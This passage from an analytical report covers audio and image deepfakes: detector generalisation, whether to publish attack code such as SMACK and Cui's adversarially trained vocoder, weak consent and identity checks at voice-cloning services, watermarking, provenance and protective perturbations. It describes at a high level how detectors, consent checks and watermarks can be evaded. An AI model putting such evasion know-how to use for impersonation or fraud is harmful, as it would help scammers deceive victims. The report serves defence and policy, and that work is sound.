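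A more serious problem was that detectors did worse on unfamiliar recordings. Four of the top five teams in the open condition tested their systems on samples from three earlier ASVspoof contests and from In-the-Wild, the collection of everyday real and fake speech. The systems' EERs were 3.3% to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 but 6.9% to 26.6% on the other sets, with all but one result above 10%. Most of the older fakes came from less advanced synthesisers, so the detectors had probably learned features of the ASVspoof 5 recordings that don't apply elsewhere.

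### What research teams released

The ASVspoof organisers published the recordings and the baseline detectors. Citing ethical reasons, they withheld the protocols and tools for generating the attacks, although detection researchers can request the protocols. The release therefore gives defenders more than half a million fakes to test against without giving attackers a ready-made generator. The restriction has limited effect, because Todisco and colleagues published Malacopula's code and several of the synthesisers are freely available.

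Other teams made different choices:

| Work | Code and trained models | Notice to affected vendors | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todisco and colleagues (Malacopula) | Code and audio examples | No commercial target | An existing detector, AASIST |
| Cui and colleagues | Code and audio samples, with no mention of trained weights | No commercial target | None |
| Yu and colleagues (SMACK) | Code, pre-trained speech models and adversarial recordings | None mentioned in the repository | Two existing detectors, which mostly failed |
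| Choi and colleagues (MonTi) | Code and data | No commercial target | None, though they proposed two |
| Zeng and colleagues (FraudBench) | Code | No commercial target | Adversarial training, clipping and combined models |

Notifying vendors matters most for SMACK, because it misled commercial transcription services. Its public code can connect to two of them, and the installation instructions include nothing about misuse or notifying the companies. This is weak evidence that the companies weren't told, since researchers usually describe such notifications in a paper.

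Cui and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their method, and they ask people to use it only for defensive research. Zeng and colleagues likewise intend FraudBench for auditing and defence, "not as operational guidance for committing fraud". These statements do not stop people from downloading the code for other uses.

Publishing the weights of a vocoder trained with Cui's method would save an attacker much more work than SMACK's published models do. SMACK's are general speech models, so an attacker still has to search for the right prosody for each recording. Yu and colleagues estimate that this takes one to eight hours, and the search can fail. Cui's method needs no search because everything the trained vocoder produces is already adversarial. But withholding the weights would give only limited protection, since the whole experiment ran on one workstation with a single consumer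 graphics card.

### The case for open release

Other researchers can check a published attack more easily if they can run it. Papers often omit details that the code would show, such as how Pang and Li's generator produces a complete insurance claim. Independent tests can also correct inflated claims, as they did for several image attacks.

Defenders can also train on published attacks. In the 2026 analysis, the organisers trained the same detector on different datasets and tested it on 14 collections of real and fake speech. Its overall EER was 21.8% after training on the ASVspoof 2019 data and 15.2% after training on the ASVspoof 5 data. The ASVspoof 5 training set contains no adversarial filters, and its speakers and recording conditions differ from those in the older data, as do its synthesisers, so the improvement supports sharing varied recordings but isn't evidence for sharing attack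 generators.

The best argument for releasing a generator is that fixed recordings can't adapt to a new defence. A detector trained on ASVspoof's filtered clips might learn to recognise those particular filters and fail against a new one. To test this, a defender has to train a new filter against the finished detector, as Alavi did with a simpler attack. Without the attack code, the defender must first rebuild the attack from the paper, and a weak reconstruction would make the detector look safer than it is.

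### The case for restriction

Reproducing Cui's attack from the paper's description alone would require understanding speech synthesis, collecting data, training several models and correcting mistakes. Someone with the finished vocoder would only need to supply text and a voice. Restricting the release of a generator therefore does most to stop people who couldn't build it themselves, probably including many fraudsters.

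Release is also hard to reverse, because researchers can delete a repository but not the copies other people have made. Every bank or platform has to update its own detector, and some will be slow. Supporters of release can reply that an attack trained against particular detectors may lose much of its value once defenders retrain them, but this is less convincing when nobody has tested whether retraining works against the attack.

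Researchers who want neither full release nor secrecy can publish recordings but not the generator, publish code but not weights, share the generator only with researchers who apply, or wait until affected companies have had time to respond. The right choice depends on how much work a release would save an attacker and whether defenders have a tested response. The release of FraudBench is easy to defend by this standard because its attacks target models that Zeng and colleagues trained on public data, and it includes defences to compare. Cui and colleagues tested no defence, so there is a stronger case for holding back trained weights until someone has tested one.

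### Conference rules and evidence about misuse

Conferences increasingly ask authors to address these questions. Since 2025, USENIX Security, which published SMACK in 2023, has required submissions to discuss ethics. It also expects authors to share their code and data or explain why they can't. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer no if they justify it.

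These requirements can conflict for an attack generator, because reviewers need the code to check the results, but the risk of misuse may be a reason to withhold it. The rules mainly govern what authors disclose before publication, and a conference has little control over how people use the code afterwards.

None of the papers on these attacks offers evidence that stating the intended use or restricting access has reduced misuse. Such evidence would be difficult to collect because fraudsters rarely reveal which tools they used, and a fake that passes a detector may never be noticed. A fair study would also have to compare similar tools released in different ways, because researchers are more likely to restrict the dangerous ones.

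In the contest, YourTTS was harder for the open-condition detectors than any of the filtered attacks, although nobody had designed it to evade detection. Withholding Malafide and Malacopula would therefore have left attackers an effective alternative. The contest measured detection errors rather than actual fraud, but its results give some indirect evidence that controls on ordinary voice generators could matter more than restrictions on specialised attack code.

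## Checks on public voice and image generators

Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a US Senate subcommittee that scammers who use synthetic speech usually rely on commercial tools, many of them free or cheap. The companies that make these tools can check who signs up, whether a speaker agreed to have their voice cloned, and what the user asks for. They can also mark the output so that others can recognise it later.

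These checks work best when the company runs the generator on its own servers. YourTTS, the hardest attack for the best detectors in ASVspoof 5 to catch, is free to download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no account and can delete any code that adds a watermark.

### Access and identity

In March 2025, the US non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, announced in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available recordings. They chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards, so the results don't represent the whole market.

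Four of the products required only a name, an email address or both to open an account. Brookman recommends that companies also collect payment card details, so they can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. This might deter some people, but a criminal can use a stolen card. ElevenLabs already charged for cloning, and Biometric Update, a trade publication, pointed out that a $5 fee is not much of a barrier.

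A company can also limit cloning to customers it has approved. OpenAI did this with Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says the company developed the model in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's preset voices, but offered cloning only to a small group of partners. The partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. They couldn't let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the output and monitored its use.

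Voice Engine was still not widely available in June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). OpenAI now offers "custom voices" made from recordings, but only to eligible customers who contact its sales team, and each organisation can create at most 20. The current documentation doesn't mention Voice Engine, so custom voices may use a different model. Any developer who uses OpenAI's models can create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", but OpenAI's rules forbid describing a real person.

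Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a generator, but someone OpenAI turns away can try another company. Some frauds also don't need a cloned voice. A caller claiming to be from the tax office can use any convincing voice, including a preset one.

### Consent of the speaker

Consumer Reports found that a tick box was the only consent check at four of the six companies. The table combines Brookman's account with that of NBC Miami:

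| Product | Account needs only a name or email | Consent check | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | No | Tick box | Didn't prevent cloning |
| Speechify | Yes | Tick box | Didn't prevent cloning |
| PlayHT | Yes | Tick box | Didn't prevent cloning |
| Lovo | Yes | Tick box | Didn't prevent cloning |
| Resemble AI | No | Live recording | Accepted a played recording |
| Descript | Yes | Spoken consent statement | Somewhat effective |

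Descript had the best consent check but one of the weakest identity checks. Its spoken consent statement is hard to fake unless someone has already cloned the voice with another service, so a company without an effective consent check can undermine its competitors' checks.

OpenAI requires two recordings for a custom voice. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence of consent. The other is the sample that the model imitates. The system rejects the request if the speaker departs from the sentence or if the two voices don't match. One way to do this is to compare voice vectors, as speaker verification systems do. With $c$ as the consent recording, $r$ as the sample and $f$ as the speaker recognition model, such a check accepts the pair if

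$$\cos\big(f(c),f(r)\big)\ge\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \text{transcript}(c)=\text{required sentence}$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ stops more impostors but also rejects more honest speakers who have a cold or a different microphone.

Brookman recommends a unique script for each request, because an old recording of the speaker is unlikely to contain it. But a clone made with another service can read any script, and would probably match the sample too. The company would need a speech deepfake detector to notice the clone, and speech from a generator trained to mislead detectors could get past it. SMACK misled both transcription and speaker recognition systems, so an attacker could also try to mislead the consent check directly.

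Microsoft's consent statement requires speakers to give their own name and the name of the company that will use their voice. OpenAI's statement gives permission to OpenAI without naming the customer, although its system won't accept a consent recording from another customer's project. Neither statement limits what the synthetic voice may be used to say.

A newer test suggests that a company can add a consent check without making cloning much harder. In July 2026, law students at UCLA prepared the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) to US regulators about Speechify. Speechify's cloning tool showed users a script to read aloud, which it had apparently not done in the earlier Consumer Reports test. But the testers report that the tool accepted a recording of different words, and that users could skip the script by uploading a file.

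These are allegations by an advocacy group about one product, and Speechify may dispute them. Still, anyone with an account could repeat the test, and the result shows why an assessment should try to get past each safeguard instead of just listing them.

### Refusing voices and requests

A company can refuse to clone certain people's voices. In 2024, OpenAI proposed a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. ElevenLabs' *Safety* page describes a block on celebrity and other high-risk voices, and Biometric Update reports that this block covers hundreds of public figures.

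Longer lists require stricter matching. Suppose a system compares each new voice with 500 protected ones and wrongly reports a match in 0.1% of comparisons. If the errors are independent, the chance of refusing an ordinary customer is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}\approx 39\%$$

To refuse only 1% of ordinary customers, the system could make only about one false match in every 50,000 comparisons. A threshold that strict would let more imitations of protected people through, especially from noisy recordings.

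A list of public figures doesn't protect the private people imitated in many family emergency scams. Consumer Reports collected accounts from grandparents who had heard what sounded like a grandchild asking for money after an accident. To include everyone on such a list, a company would first have to collect everyone's voice.

Companies can also refuse to generate speech from certain texts. The Consumer Federation of America's testers gave Speechify several well-known scam scripts, including a call from an arrested grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail, and it generated all of them. It also used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to generate the message that scammers had sent to New Hampshire voters in 2024. Brookman says the original caller used ElevenLabs.

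A filter could catch these scripts because they are well known. It would have more trouble with "Grandma, it's me, please call me back", which is harmless in most contexts. The words alone rarely show whether the speaker is the real grandchild. Text prompts for images can look harmless too. VENOM, the diffusion attack described earlier, uses an ordinary text prompt and introduces the attack during the denoising steps, so a filter that checks only the prompt would miss it.

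OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how the company checks spoken conversations with its current voice models as they happen. If the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a safety message or end the conversation. OpenAI also had internal and external testers try to make the models misbehave with these safeguards turned off. It reports that the models already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation in early tests, before it built further protections for other risks.

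This is some evidence that the models are hard to use for impersonation, but it comes from the developer, and the system card doesn't include the number of attempts or successes. Its numerical results cover other risks, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. In ChatGPT, the models speak with nine preset voices, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes safeguards against imitating a real person.

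### How a watermark works

A watermark is a small change to a recording or picture that people shouldn't notice but a matching detector can recognise. It resembles an adversarial perturbation, except that the network that adds it and the network that detects it are trained together so that detection succeeds.

AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta and Inria released in 2024, works this way for speech. A generator receives a recording $x$ and produces a faint signal $w(x)$ of the same length. The marked recording is the sum of the two:

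$$x_w=x+w(x)$$

During training, the system removes the watermark from random parts of the recording and applies ordinary edits, such as compression and filtering. The detector then estimates, for each sample $t$ of the sound wave, the probability $p_t$ that the watermark is present. With $m_t=1$ where it is present and 0 elsewhere, the detection loss over $T$ samples is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[m_t\log p_t+(1-m_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

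Other losses keep the watermark hard to hear. Because the detector classifies each audio sample separately, it can find a few seconds of synthetic speech inside a longer real recording. The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message, enough to distinguish 65,536 models or versions.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, uses the same general idea for images. One network slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and a second network, trained with the first, recognises the resulting pattern. The pattern extends across the image, so it can survive moderate cropping or compression.

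Every watermark detector needs a threshold, which trades missed watermarks against false alarms. As a simplified example, suppose a detector reads 16 bits from a file and compares them with a secret pattern. In an unmarked file, each bit matches by chance half the time, so a detector that requires all 16 to match raises a false alarm on one in 65,536 unmarked files, on average. If compression flips each of these bits in a marked file with a probability of 5%, all 16 survive in only 44% of marked files, and the detector misses the other 56%.

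If the detector accepts 14 or more matching bits, it finds 96% of the compressed files, but the false alarm rate rises from 0.0015% to 0.21%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate and the edits used in the test. OpenAI has added SynthID to its images since May 2026 and to supported audio since July, but it doesn't give these rates in its announcement or developer guide.

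### Signed provenance data

C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. C2PA data are attached to the file and, unlike a watermark, leave the picture or sound itself unchanged.

The software that creates an image writes a record of how and when it did so. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the signer's public certificate to check the signature. If someone alters the image or the record afterwards, the hash or signature no longer matches.

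The signature identifies who issued the record and shows whether anyone has changed it, but it doesn't prove that the record is true or complete. The signature is also easy to lose, because many websites delete attached data when a user uploads a file, and a screenshot creates a new file without that data.

A watermark is more likely to survive such changes but usually carries much less information. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore combines the two for images. People can still strip the data and weaken the watermark.

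### Detection and tracing afterwards

OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks audio for SynthID and images for both signals. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) notes that the tool can't check videos.

A positive result is good evidence that OpenAI's tools produced or edited the file, but a negative result is much less informative. OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide lists several reasons the tool might miss the company's own files, including a damaged watermark or an older model that didn't add one. The tool also doesn't recognise other companies' output, so a newspaper that treated every negative result as proof that a recording was real would accept most fakes from other generators.

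Classifiers that look for traces of synthesis don't need a watermark, but they can make more errors than watermark detectors. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its image classifier recognised about 98% of pictures from its DALL·E 3 generator and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of pictures not made by AI. If a website received a million pictures, of which 10,000 came from DALL·E 3 and the rest were real, the classifier would flag about 9,800 of the synthetic pictures and up to 4,950 real ones. Up to about a third of the flagged pictures would therefore be real. ElevenLabs offers a similar classifier for speech made with its own generator.

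Checks like these are more useful to a journalist than to someone on a call. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes a 2024 case in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million during a video call with deepfakes of several executives. An employee in that position is unlikely to record the call and upload it to a detection website before acting. ElevenLabs works with other organisations on detecting deepfakes in real time.

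Tracing a recording to a person requires more than detection. A watermark might identify the company whose generator made the recording, but the company would still have to match it to an account. If that account had only a false name and a disposable email address, the investigation might end there. Tracing therefore depends partly on the identity check at sign-up.

Banks can reduce their risk without help from voice-cloning companies if they stop using voice recognition to protect accounts, as OpenAI recommended in 2024.

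### Perturbations that protect a speaker

Speakers can also try to make their recordings harder to clone by adding a perturbation before publishing them. The perturbation is meant to keep the voice recognisable to people but make a cloning model learn the wrong voice. This protection is an adversarial attack on the cloning model.

Pu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *FreeTalk*, designed such a method for users who don't know which model a cloner will use. FreeTalk converts the recording to a spectrogram $s$, adds noise $\delta$ to a middle band of frequencies, and converts the result back to sound:

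$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ISTFT}(s+\lambda\,\delta\cdot\text{mask})$$

ISTFT turns a spectrogram back into a sound wave, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. The surrogate, a speaker recognition model, turns the original and protected recordings into voice vectors, and FreeTalk adjusts the noise to push the two vectors apart. FreeTalk also smooths the noise to limit the damage to sound quality, and tests the noise on shifted and noisy copies so that its effect doesn't depend on exact timing.

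The mask is supposed to limit the noise to the important parts of the chosen band. But the formula as written sets the threshold at the band's quietest point, so every louder point passes and noise enters almost the entire band.

FreeTalk can also compute one perturbation for a speaker and reuse it on recordings of any length, which saves computation, as AdvGAN does for images. Pu and colleagues tested FreeTalk on five speech synthesis models and two datasets, and report satisfactory protection and high speech quality. They also found that a transcription system could still use the protected speech.

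*MUTE* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of deepfake, in which a model animates a photograph of a face to match a voice recording. MUTE alters the recording so that the lips no longer match the words. It first disturbs the attention layers that connect sounds to parts of the face, then the model's representation of the sound at each moment.

Denoising software tends to remove faint sounds in quiet parts of a recording, so MUTE concentrates its perturbation where the speech is loud. Kim and colleagues tested MUTE on 50 clips from each of two video datasets and report that it consistently worsened lip synchronisation, including on models it had not been developed on, and still worked after denoising and other edits.

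However, bad lip synchronisation doesn't prevent voice cloning. Someone could clone the voice from a protected recording and use the clean synthetic speech to animate the face. MUTE therefore has an optional loss that also disguises the speaker's identity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}=\cos\big(E(x),E(x^{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $E$ turns a recording into a voice vector, and $x^{\text{adv}}$ is the protected recording. Lowering the loss makes the vectors for the two voices less similar. MUTE uses two different models for $E$, which should help the protection transfer to an unfamiliar cloning system.

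Someone cloning a voice can first clean the recording with the purification methods that protect speech recognition from adversarial noise, which could also remove protective noise. In tests by Bai and colleagues, AudioPure undid most of the damage from an attack on speaker recognition that wasn't designed to counter it. The tests didn't involve protective perturbations, but they show how much of a speaker's identity purification can recover.

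Cloners also have an advantage in timing, because a speaker must choose the perturbation before publishing a recording, while a cloner can wait for a better model or a better way to remove the perturbation. Most people already have unprotected recordings online. Some services need only a few seconds of speech, so one old video may be enough to clone a voice.

### What EU law requires and NIST recommends

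Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes in a professional capacity must disclose that the content is artificial, but the rules are lighter for obvious art and satire.

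These obligations began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October, citing the AI Act.

A code of practice published on 10 June 2026 gives companies practical steps for meeting the rules. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but the obligations in Article 50 are binding. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

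Article 50 should make synthetic content from law-abiding companies easier to recognise. It doesn't require a company to verify its customers' identities or obtain a speaker's consent, though other laws may. It also has little direct effect on criminals who run their own generators, because they are unlikely to label what they produce.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 report on synthetic content covers watermarks, provenance data and detection, and warns that no single technique solves the problem. In separate guidance on generative AI that year, NIST recommends testing systems before release, tracking where content came from and disclosing incidents. A company following this advice could test its generator against detectors, but NIST doesn't set a standard for that test.

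### Testing a generator against detectors

The checks described so far cover who uses a generator, whom the output imitates, what it contains and where it came from, but not whether it misleads a classifier. For example, a customer could verify their identity, clone their own voice and ask for a harmless sentence, and the service could add a valid watermark. A speech deepfake detector that doesn't look for watermarks could still classify the recording as real.

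A watermark would help a bank that checks for that watermark, but not one that relies on a general detector. The tests in the GPT-Live system card included "audio-specific perturbations", but the card doesn't report whether detectors recognise the models' speech.

A release test could measure this directly. For each detector $D$, testers would choose a threshold $\tau$ at which it wrongly flags a fixed share of real recordings, say 1%. They would then generate $n$ clips $x_i$ with the new model and calculate the share that the detector misses:

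$$M_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[D(x_i)<\tau\big]$$

Here a higher score means a clip is more likely to be synthetic. Testers would repeat the measurement with the previous model at the same threshold. If the detector missed 5% of the old model's clips and 30% of the new one's, the new model would get past it six times as often. With 1,000 clips, the statistical uncertainty on the 30% would be about 3 percentage points. The equal error rate is less suitable because it doesn't keep the threshold fixed.

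The panel should include detectors that the developer didn't use during training. Otherwise, a vocoder trained against RawNet2 might appear dangerous only when tested on RawNet2, or a developer might tune the model to do well on a known test. The clips should cover several languages and voices, with and without phone compression. Testers should match the loudness of the old and new clips, since loudness alone explained much of one increase in Shin's experiments.

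An attacker can also search for unusual outputs that mislead a detector, as SMACK does by varying prosody. Testers could try this in a fixed number of attempts, using the controls customers would have, such as speaking style or the text prompt. They would record how often the search succeeds and whether the company's monitoring flags the repeated requests.

For an image generator, the test would measure how often standard classifiers mislabel its pictures. People would first have to confirm what each picture shows. Testers would also need to know the error rate for pictures made in ordinary use, since classifiers mislabel many generated pictures even without an attack, as happened in the VENOM experiments.

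A higher miss rate wouldn't necessarily be a reason to cancel a release, because more natural speech may be harder to detect even if nobody trained the generator to evade detectors. The developer could give samples to detector makers, let them retrain, and then repeat the test on new clips. If the miss rate fell without more false alarms on real speech, a short delay before release would give banks and platforms time to update their detectors. If the miss rate stayed high, the case for restricting access to the generator would be stronger.
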